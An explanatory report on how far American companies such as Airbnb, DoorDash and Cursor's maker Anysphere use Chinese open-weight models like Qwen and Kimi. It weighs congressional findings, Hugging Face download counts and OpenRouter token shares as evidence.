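# Does Silicon Valley run on Chinese open-weight AI models?

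## What was claimed, and what Airbnb and other companies run

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They cost a great deal to train, and for several years almost all of the best-known ones came from American companies. During 2025, developers in China released a series of models that were nearly as good as the American ones and free for anyone to download. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, makes the Qwen family of models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes GLM. DeepSeek and MiniMax release models under their own names.

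By November 2025 it was common to hear that Silicon Valley ran on Chinese open-weight models. Al Jazeera's *China's AI is quietly making big inroads in Silicon Valley* (2025) described Chinese models as "becoming integral to the operations of American companies". The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had said on his podcast that a company he works with had moved major workloads to Kimi K2, which he called "just a ton cheaper than OpenAI and Anthropic", according to a Bloomberg Opinion column copied on the website Neon Vagabond. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, told The Wire China (2025) that he had heard of "many other high profile cases" among the most valued American startups, but he did not name them. In *Silicon Valley is quietly running on Chinese open source models*, a pseudonymous forum user, jimmytoan, later cited Airbnb, Shopify and the coding-tool makers Cursor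 and Cognition as proof. The post also claims that Shopify saved $5 million a year by switching to Qwen, but that figure needs a better source.

The claim that Silicon Valley runs on Chinese open-weight models can mean three things. The first is that Qwen has become more popular with developers than Llama, Meta's previously leading family of models, as measured by downloads and the number of new models built from it. The second is that many American companies use Chinese models somewhere in their business. The third, and strongest, is that American companies could not easily do without them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an engineer may download Qwen and never use it, and a company may use it every day and still be able to replace it within a week.

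### What it means to run an open-weight model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The OpenAI models behind ChatGPT are closed, which means that OpenAI keeps the weights. To answer a guest with one of these models, Airbnb sends the guest's question over the internet and pays for the amount of text processed. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, so Airbnb can copy the weights onto servers that it owns or rents and run the model there, which is called self-hosting. Alibaba then receives neither the question nor a fee, and it has no direct way of knowing how much Airbnb uses the model.

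Having the weights also lets a company change them. In fine-tuning, engineers train the finished model a little further on their own data. A travel company might use old support cases to teach the model how to reply well to a customer about a cancelled booking. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told The Wire China that a startup can "pull those weights off the internet" and adapt them with data that nobody else has. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a company can also keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions, an option that customers of a closed model lack because they have no copy.

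### Chesky's remark and its retellings

The most quoted evidence that Silicon Valley runs on Chinese open-weight models is an October 2025 Bloomberg interview with Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive. Lung (2025) reported his answers on two separate matters in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*.

The headline concerned a possible link between Airbnb's app and ChatGPT. OpenAI had just begun to let other companies offer their services inside the chatbot, and the travel companies Booking and Expedia had arranged to do so. Chesky is a friend of OpenAI's chief executive and had advised the company on the feature, but he held back because he "didn't think it was quite ready". Airbnb's members are verified, and he wanted its app to be almost self-contained inside ChatGPT. He repeated the point on CNBC the next day. According to Stocktwits' *Airbnb CEO Brian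 Chesky Says OpenAI's ChatGPT Is Not 'Robust Enough' Yet*, he was talking about OpenAI's software development kit, its tools for connecting apps.

Airbnb's customer service agent answers users' questions and helps them change or cancel reservations. Airbnb had opened it to all its English-language users in the United States that May, and said 15% fewer users now needed a human representative. Chesky said the agent drew on 13 models, from OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and "open source providers". "We're relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model," he said, calling it "very good" and "also fast and cheap". He said Airbnb also used OpenAI's latest models, but not "that much in production" (the live service customers use), because faster and cheaper models existed.

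Chesky described a mix of models in which Airbnb relied a lot on Qwen and little on OpenAI's models. He gave no percentages and did not say which tasks went to which model. The Information reported this accurately and kept the ChatGPT tie-up separate from the service agent, but many other outlets did not. Al Jazeera wrote that Airbnb had "opted for" Qwen over ChatGPT, and The Wire China that it favoured Qwen over ChatGPT for its chatbot. MENA Startup Digest's *Airbnb Selects Alibaba's Qwen AI Over ChatGPT For Customer Service Needs* combined the two parts of the interview and gave the unfinished state of ChatGPT's connecting tools as a reason for picking Qwen. Global CIO's *Airbnb chooses Alibaba's Chinese AI agent over ChatGPT* made a bigger mistake, saying Airbnb had chosen Quark, a chatbot app that Alibaba builds on Qwen and that Chesky had not mentioned.

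In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted in its announcement, two committee chairmen wrote that Airbnb had publicly said it was relying on Qwen "over American alternatives" because it was fast and cheap. Chesky had not said that Airbnb chose Qwen over American alternatives, and two of the three suppliers he named were American.

Most of these versions are partly true. Chesky did prefer cheaper models to OpenAI's for most live work, and he singled out Qwen for praise. But the retellings omit that Airbnb runs many models at once and gives each the work that suits it. The word "chose" is misleading because Airbnb never faced a single choice between a Chinese supplier and an American one.

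### What the House investigation learned

Two Republican chairmen wrote that letter, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee. They wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* lists some of what they wanted from Airbnb: the Chinese models it was using or testing, any security evaluation it had done on the weights before deployment, and the total volume of customer data those models had processed.

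Chesky responded in May, saying in Bloomberg's *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba or any other Chinese company, and that "they don't have access to any data". If Airbnb hosts Qwen itself, this can be true alongside his earlier statement that the company relied on the model a lot.

In July the committees also asked DoorDash, the food delivery company, about its use of Chinese AI. Their letter cited a post in which DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang described handing lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6, according to *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays CNBC's reporting. A DoorDash spokesperson replied, without mentioning China, that the company looked forward to explaining how it used AI, "including American-developed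 frontier models and open-weight models".

The chairmen published their findings on 20 November 2026 in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). All three companies had handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff, so the passages about them rest largely on the companies' own disclosures. Those passages are much better evidence than an interview remark or a forum post, even though the chairmen were arguing a case.

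Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on a service provider's US-based servers. One powers the assistant for guests and hosts, which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Another, which Airbnb has fine-tuned, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with Alibaba and has paid it nothing. IANS reports that the committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. Qwen does real work at Airbnb, but it is unclear how much of each exchange it handles, because the assistant combined 13 models, at least in 2025.

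DoorDash uses a wider range. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It too had paid the developers nothing. Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026) notes that DoorDash counted a family once its computing and serving costs had reached $5,000. The total for all 25 could therefore have been as little as $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size. Actual spending may be many times higher, but the count is a measure of variety and gives very little indication of how heavily DoorDash uses the models.

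Anysphere's case is different because the Chinese model sits inside a product the company sells under its own name. Cursor is a program that helps people write software, and Composer 2, released in March 2026, is Anysphere's flagship model. Anysphere marketed it as performing as well as the leading American systems at a lower cost, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Anysphere had built it by training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 further on code. The House committees wrote that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Anysphere then confirmed it, and its technical report now lists Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. An earlier Cursor tool had prompted similar speculation in late 2025, when users noticed that it sometimes switched into Chinese characters. Anysphere did not respond when The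 Wire China asked about it.

Of these companies, DoorDash gave the most direct answer about how readily it could replace its Chinese models. It estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but that most of its other uses could move to a different model almost immediately. A company under investigation has some reason to make switching sound easy. Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but it has set no timetable and made no decision (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

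Airbnb's position is harder to judge. Replacing Qwen would take time because Airbnb would have to fine-tune and test another model, but it has its own data and skills for doing so. Its technology chief, Ahmad Al-Dahle, used to lead generative AI at Meta. Airbnb may also be able to use technology from an AI lab that Chesky has founded on his own. *Airbnb can buy into Chesky's AI lab as revenue grows 19%* (Dina, 2026) reported that Airbnb has a licence to use some of what the lab produces. Airbnb has not disclosed what the lab is building, so it is too early to call the lab's technology a substitute for Qwen.

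After the findings came out, none of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Airbnb also declined to comment to CNBC.

### Why companies choose these models

Price comes up in nearly every account. In late 2025 Chinese models typically cost users about a fifth as much as foreign ones, according to SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models. MiniMax advertised its M2 model at 8% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with comparable scores on several tests. The Wire China, which reports both figures, also quotes Aman Sharma, co-founder of a Florida firm that helps businesses build AI products. He said an average startup cares about the speed and quality of the results and, at scale, the cost.

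Prices like MiniMax's apply to customers who send their requests to a model's developer. Airbnb and DoorDash pay no developer, but they do pay for servers, and that bill depends heavily on the model's size. A model with fewer parameters needs less computation for each word, so it answers faster and takes up less hardware. Qwen comes in many sizes, so a company can pick the smallest one that does the job. Summarising a support call, for example, does not require the most capable model. Using a smaller model is probably most of what "fast and cheap" means in practice, although Chesky did not say which sizes Airbnb runs.

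The models also have to be good enough, and by 2026 some experienced buyers thought they were. *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) begins with Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, who had switched to Kimi. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the startup Lindy had dropped Anthropic's tools altogether in favour of DeepSeek's V4 models. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that the shift was due to cost, capability and the availability of open models.

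Availability may matter more than the usual account suggests. A company that wants its own copy of a model, to fine-tune and keep on its own servers, cannot get one at any price from a developer that sells only closed models. It has to choose an open-weight model, and Chinese developers are strong in that field. Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* cited a November 2025 ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which they had made four of the top five. A year later, the best American open-weight model stood tenth in the most recent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. For this kind of buyer, the realistic alternative to Qwen is often another open-weight model, and there is a good chance that it is Chinese too.

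Some buyers avoid Chinese models. Nathan Benaich, a London venture capitalist, told The Wire China that a model's origin matters most in government work and in high-stakes business uses where security is the top priority. In a July 2025 survey by Artificial Analysis, up to 82% of users were open to Chinese models if the servers were outside China, as they are in Airbnb's arrangement.

### How far three companies can stand for the rest

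Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all make serious use of Chinese models, and none is an obscure firm. But all three were known users before the committ​ee chairmen questioned them. The chairmen wrote to Airbnb after Chesky's interview, to Anysphere after the origin of Composer 2 had come out, and to DoorDash after its founder's post. Because the companies were already known users, their cases don't show how many others would have reported using no Chinese models. The committees called the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

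The selection could also understate the use of Chinese models. Anysphere's customers did not know they were using one until an outsider identified it, and other products may contain Chinese models that nobody has identified yet. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee reported as their first finding that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the developers nothing, so their use does not appear in any Chinese company's sales. People who wanted a figure for the whole industry turned to download counts, which are public.

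## What Hugging Face downloads and derivatives measure

Hugging Face is the American website where developers publish most open-weight models. It shows a download count for each model, and these counts are the main evidence that Qwen has become more popular with developers than Llama. People also cite the counts as evidence that American companies depend on Chinese models, but they are much weaker evidence of that.

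### How Hugging Face counts

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and a large model's weights may fill dozens of them. To avoid counting one copy as dozens of downloads, Hugging Face counts requests for only one kind of file in the folder. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, this is usually config.json, a small text file of settings. Every request for it counts as a download, even if a program asks only for the file's details and never fetches the file, so a model can gain a download without anyone receiving its weights.

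Hugging Face's download figures also include repeat requests and are "not deduplicated by user", according to *Publisher Analytics*, its guide for paying customers to its statistics. But for datasets, everything fetched from one internet address within five minutes counts as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*.

A derivative is a published model made from another model, for example by fine-tuning it. The publisher can add a tag naming the parent model, and researchers count these tags. If a company fine-tunes Qwen and keeps the result private, as Airbnb seems to have done with the model that summarises its support calls, that model is not counted.

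### Qwen's rise from 2023 to 2026

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the most detailed record for language models. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who told The Wire China about unnamed startups using Chinese models, and Florian Brand tracked about 1,500 text-generating models released since ChatGPT. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures going back to November 2023, from which they removed abnormal spikes. Since the summer of 2025, they have collected the totals daily themselves. They assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

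In March 2025, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models passed American ones in late July, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese total. It passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million, and six months later it had almost twice as many, 942.1 million to 476.0 million.

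Lambert and Brand also tracked which models people were building on. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. Qwen was the parent of 1% of the derivatives published in January 2024 and 69% of those published in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026.

The dates in these two series differ because the download figures are cumulative and the derivative share is monthly. Llama's early lead stayed in the download total long after developers had begun to switch, while the derivative share reacts much sooner. Qwen had at least 40% of new derivatives from May 2025 onwards, four months before its cumulative downloads overtook Llama's.

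Lambert and Brand's earliest date for the start of Qwen's lead in derivatives, June 2024, is doubtful. They attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got through their filter, and they report that Llama's strongest period for derivatives was the second half of 2024.

### Automated requests and uncounted use

Software teams usually test their code automatically whenever someone changes it. If the code runs language models, the test has to load one, and engineers tend to pick a small model because it loads quickly and nobody needs its answers. A test that fetches such a model 100 times a day logs 36,500 downloads a year. But a company that copies a model to its own servers once and uses it to answer millions of customers may log a single download. Airbnb uses a self-hosted Qwen model to answer guests every day, yet this could add very few downloads to the count.

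*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that vLLM, a program many developers use to run open-weight models, automatically downloaded a tiny Meta model, OPT-125M, as part of its tests, although hardly anyone was using that model for anything else. vLLM also loaded OPT-125M when a user did not name a model, according to Red Hat's *Complete list of vLLM server arguments*. In newer vLLM documentation, that default is Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the Qwen3 series.

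By May 2026 Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million downloads, more than any other model of its size that Lambert and Brand track. No one has published a figure for how many came from tests and default settings. Some engineers do use it for testing. A Hugging Face page titled *Qwen3-0.6B (CI source mirror)* offers a copy of the model solely for automated tests.

The most extreme example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model outside the Qwen family that turns sentences into numbers so that a search program can compare them. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). That is about three-quarters as many as the entire Qwen family had in the same period. Of the 25 most downloaded models, 13 dated from 2022 and none from 2026.

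Researchers disagree about what such numbers mean. Longpre and colleagues attribute most downloads of pre-2023 models to outdated software that keeps loading them without meaningful use. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* takes the same pattern as a sign that companies have built the older models into working products. Both are probably right about some of the downloads. A search system that fetches its model each time a server starts is in real use, but the download count doesn't distinguish it from outdated software that loads a model for no meaningful purpose.

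Download counts also leave out some kinds of use. Cloud companies serve customers from their own copies of popular models, and developers can get models from other sites, including Alibaba's ModelScope. No one knows whether this uncounted use exceeds the automated requests. But the automated requests are mainly for small models, so they probably inflate Qwen's count more than those of developers such as Moonshot AI that release mostly large models.

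### Small models and large ones

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax combined (32.8 million).

Downloads are a poor guide to commercial importance. Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot's models in the first seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research. Yet Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to build its flagship model, Composer 2.

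Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. A Qwen model ranks first only in the two smallest classes.

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Most downloaded Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B (108M) | Qwen3-0.6B (108M) |
| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8M) | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8M) |
| 7–9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4M) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (133.8M) |
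| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI (68.3M) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (37.6M) |
| 50–100B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6M) | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct (15.3M) |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI (37.8M) | Qwen3-235B-A22B (4.4M) |
| Over 250B | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8M) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (3.8M) |

Ranking models individually understates Qwen's position in the middle of the table, because Alibaba releases so many models. Adding up all the Qwen models in each top ten puts the family ahead of Llama at 7–9B and ahead of OpenAI at 10–50B. Qwen is behind in the three largest classes. Meta's Llama models lead at 50–100B, with about 48 million downloads to Qwen's 28 million. OpenAI leads at 100–250B with a single model. Above 250B, DeepSeek has 47% of all tracked downloads.

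The Chinese lead is therefore strongest among small models, where automated requests also distort the download count most. Small models are useful for many tasks, but a lead there is weak evidence of what American companies use for their hardest ones.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

Lambert and Brand know that comparing a 1B model with a 400B model is unfair to the larger one, which costs far more to run. They designed the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to compare models of similar size and age:

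RAM(*m*, *t*) = D(*m*, *t*) / C₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here D is the number of downloads that model *m* had *t* days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among models in the same size class, *b*, at the same age. A model scores 1 if its downloads equal C₁₀. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place over the average because one very popular model can greatly raise an average.

Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after its release. The tenth-best model in the 1–5B class had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8. That is a strong launch, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored much higher, with 19 after a week and 20 after six months. The score of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, another large American model, fell from 17 at first to 11 after 60 days.

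The metric makes the American position look better than the raw totals do, at least among large models, but it does not reverse the overall picture. In the class above 250 billion parameters, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 20 at 30 days, and Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 in its first week to 9.6 after 90 days. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the period Lambert and Brand tracked.

The correction also narrows the download gap between small and large models. In a report that spring on the site's activity, Hugging Face (2026) cited RAM data in which the typical top-ten model between 1B and 9B had only about four times as many downloads as models above 100B. RAM still uses the same download counts, however, so a model that is widely used in automated tests will score well. It also rates each model separately, so it doesn't capture the advantage Alibaba gets from offering dozens.

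### Do other data agree?

Lambert calls downloads "a very noisy metric" in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, but the best one available. He and Brand answer the objections by saying that all the usage data they could find correlate strongly with the download counts and show the same trends. Their main example is OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models also overtook American ones in 2025.

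OpenRouter's data is good evidence against the idea that automated tests created the Chinese lead, because customers pay for most of what they send through such a service. It is less helpful for judging Qwen's position, since DeepSeek led on OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but preferred Hugging Face downloads with the repeats filtered out, because OpenRouter's users and selection of models are limited.

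### Alibaba's 3 billion downloads

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), published no more than a day earlier, reported 2.045 billion downloads for the year so far and 151,448 derivatives, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. TNW described Alibaba's download figure as about a third larger than Hugging Face's, but 3 billion is about 47% more than 2.045 billion.

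News outlets disagreed on what period the 3 billion downloads covered. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Qwen had reached the figure "in the past six months". eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) described it as a cumulative total across all platforms, as did a China Daily article that CCPIT republished as *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

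Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads fits the other numbers better if it is cumulative. In January, the Qwen team reported 700 million downloads on Hugging Face, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). Adding the 2,045 million for 2026 gives about 2.75 billion, which leaves roughly 250 million for ModelScope and other sites. If the 3 billion covered only six months, those sites would have to account for at least 955 million. Both companies' figures are probably reasonable, with Alibaba's covering all sites to date and Hugging Face's covering only its own downloads in 2026.

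The derivative totals differ mostly because sources define "derivative" differently. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba may have used the wider definition, and may have added models from other sites. Even the narrower definition is broad. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format for running them on ordinary computers, and also calls these derivatives. Lambert and Brand exclude such copies.

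Qwen still ranks first despite all this. Google's models had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, and Meta's had 227 million. Qwen also had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models, according to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, and developers were adding 180 to 210 more each day.

### From 17% to 41%

Longpre and colleagues reported in late 2025 that Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. Hugging Face's spring report put the Chinese share at 41%, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share in the same data as 36.5%. Comparing the two reports can give the impression that China's share more than doubled within months.

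Longpre and colleagues covered August 2024 to August 2025, while the later figures cover February 2025 to February 2026, so the periods overlap by about half a year. The methods differ much more than the periods. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, and only for models less than a year old. They also assigned no country to unaffiliated individuals, whose models had 33.8% of the downloads, or to international online groups, whose models had 23.8%.

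Many of those individuals and groups repackage models that companies have made. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads the study counted for August 2024 to August 2025. Crediting those downloads to the original developers instead would raise both the Chinese and American shares. This may explain much of the jump to 41% and 36.5%, although Hugging Face's spring report does not describe its method.

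The figures depend heavily on the method. For example, The Decoder's article on the study by Longpre and colleagues, *China wins the open model race*, gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9% for "popular new models". These numbers may come from the researchers' public dashboard, which uses less precise data than their paper.

Comparing the two countries within each count is more useful. Chinese downloads exceeded American ones by 8% in the paper and by 12% in the later figures. Both counts show a narrow Chinese lead, not a sudden doubling of China's popularity.

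### Where the downloads come from

All of these figures are worldwide, and researchers sort them by the developer's country. A download of Qwen counts as Chinese whether it comes from a test server in Frankfurt or an engineer at DoorDash in San Francisco. Hugging Face reports that Chinese models have 41% of downloads, but that figure doesn't show what share of their users are American.

Qwen's users may be concentrated outside the United States. Hugging Face's spring report found that models are typically used most in the regions where they are developed, partly because developers look for models that handle their own language well. Alibaba has also promoted Qwen to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa through its cloud service, according to Rai. Neither point measures American use.

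Hugging Face records the country each request comes from, and it sells these records, with users' identities removed, to organisations that want to study downloads of their own models. Alibaba could therefore buy the records for Qwen and count the requests from the United States. But the records would show only where the requesting computer was, and an American company may rent servers abroad. The published totals are not broken down by country, so they cannot show how many of Qwen's 2,045 million downloads in 2026 were American.

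## What share of American AI use is Chinese

The best-known figure for American use of Chinese models is 80%. It comes from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In August 2025 The Economist quoted him as giving an "80% chance" that a startup pitching to the firm was using a Chinese model. Casado later said he meant only startups that run open-weight models, which made up 20–30% of new applicants, according to CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*.

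If 20% of applicants run open-weight models and 80% of those use Chinese ones, then 16% of all applicants use a Chinese open-weight model. If 30% run open-weight models, the share is 24%.

The 16–24% figure is one investor's rough estimate, and it covers only companies that sought money from his firm. These startups are probably quicker to try new models than the average American company. The estimate also gives a startup that uses Qwen for one minor task the same weight as one that has built its whole product on Qwen.

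### How the 80% figure spread

CIW News published both versions on one page. The subtitle gives the share of American AI startups using Chinese models as 80%, while the text below gives it as 16–24%. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* uses the uncorrected figure and attributes it to partners at Andreessen Horowitz.

The figure appeared in March 2026 in *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper says that 80% of American startups build derivatives of Chinese models for their business, and credits this "rough estimate" to a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Its endnote cites only The Economist's article and leaves out Casado's correction. Casado's figure covered a minority of one firm's applicants, but the paper applies it to all American startups. The paper also describes the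 startups as building derivatives, although a company can use a Chinese model without changing it.

Luong presented the figure as one investor's rough estimate, but news coverage of the paper was less careful. Chen's Reuters article, *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns*, attributed the figure to "some estimates", as Quartz later did. AI Productivity's *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned* credited it to the Commission's report. Its readers could easily conclude that a government body had surveyed startups, when a staff analyst had repeated a remark from a magazine.

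### Token counts on OpenRouter

Token counts are better evidence than an investor's impression because they record what people actually use. Most of the published counts come from OpenRouter.

Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Their calculation excludes closed models, so it can't show how Chinese models compare with ChatGPT's or with Anthropic's Claude. OpenRouter also gave them figures for only the ten most used open-weight models each month. Meta's share falls from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later because no Llama model was in the top ten, though some developers were surely still using Llama.

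*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz that includes closed models, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Between November 2024 and November 2025, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens, other open-weight models 13.7%, and closed models from outside China about 70%. The Chinese share was as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) presents that peak weekly share on one platform as a share of worldwide use.

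Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech found a similar split. According to MIT Sloan, closed models accounted for nearly 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter in their data, even though open models cost 87% less to run.

The balance changed in 2026. In the week ending 22 November, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, about twice as many as in the whole dataset Aubakirova and colleagues studied. Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and handled 111.16 trillion tokens in total, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The other three were American and handled 19.21 trillion.

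The six Chinese models received 85% of the tokens that went to those nine models, and 53% of all tokens on the platform. The true Chinese share of the platform is above 53%, because some of the remaining 80 trillion tokens must also have gone to Chinese models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* likewise put Chinese open-weight models at more than half of all OpenRouter use by June 2026.

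DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone accounted for 65 trillion of the November tokens, or 31% of the total. Qwen, the model family at the centre of the claims about Silicon Valley, is less prominent on OpenRouter than on Hugging Face. In the year that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, developers sent DeepSeek's models 14.37 trillion tokens and Qwen's 5.59 trillion.

American models' share of OpenRouter fell even though their use grew. In one week of November 2026, the three leading American models handled more than twice as many tokens as all models on the platform had in the same week of 2025, when Yicai Global put the total at 7.18 trillion. Most of the Chinese models' gain was new use, and much of it may be work that nobody would have paid American prices for.

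### The "46% of US enterprise tokens"

These OpenRouter shares are worldwide, and more than half of the platform's use comes from outside the United States. In July 2026 CNBC reported that American companies had sent Chinese models more than 30% of their tokens in every week since 8 February, and as much as 46% in one week. These are tokens sent "via OpenRouter", according to CNBC's text as quoted by Human Progress. The share was 4.5% in the first half of 2025, according to Quartz (2026).

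Several headlines left out OpenRouter. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token Usage* (Park, 2026) mentioned the platform only in the text. Pritchard's (2026) headline was "Chinese AI Models Now Run 46% of US Enterprise Traffic". CNBC's figure excludes the traffic that American companies send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Reports later that month gave a higher share. Bloomberg put it at roughly 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gave about 58%, with a brief rise to 63% in the first week of July (*接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, roughly "Nearly 60%, triple the start of the year"). It is unclear how a series that peaked at 46% fits with one that reached 63% so soon afterwards, though both show a steep rise. They may cover different weeks or define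 an American company differently.

OpenRouter's data may not represent American business as a whole, because its customers are largely developers who want to compare models and switch between them. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it from Anthropic or a cloud provider, and has little reason to go through a marketplace. Sacra reports that Augusto Marietti, whose company Kong sells software for managing AI requests, believes large firms use a different kind of service, which runs behind their own firewalls. OpenRouter's data excludes that traffic, along with consumer apps and self-hosted models. American companies on OpenRouter are therefore probably more sensitive to price than American companies in general, and more willing to use a Chinese model.

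A competing service provides some evidence of the same trend. Vercel, the American company that runs it, told CNBC that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had spread faster than any other model it tracked in 2026. In the model's first full week, daily tokens grew about 27-fold and the number of customers about 80-fold. Such rapid growth is easier from a very small start, and Vercel's figures do not include the model's share of the total.

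### What a token count measures

Token share also doesn't measure useful work. OpenRouter counts both the text sent to a model and the text it generates. By late 2025, the average request had more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, so over 90% of the tokens counted were input. Programming requests often had more than 20,000 input tokens. A coding agent that repeatedly processes the same files can therefore account for more tokens than thousands of short customer questions.

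Some of this use is not for business. In mid-2025, about a third of the tokens sent to Chinese open-weight models were for roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters. Programming and technology made up 39%. These shares are for users worldwide and may have changed a great deal since.

### Spending and revenue

American developers look much stronger when measured by spending. An analysis cited by Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter but roughly half of the spending. Its customers paid about seven times as much per token as other OpenRouter customers. They could have switched to a cheaper model in minutes, which suggests that they thought Claude was worth the extra cost for that work.

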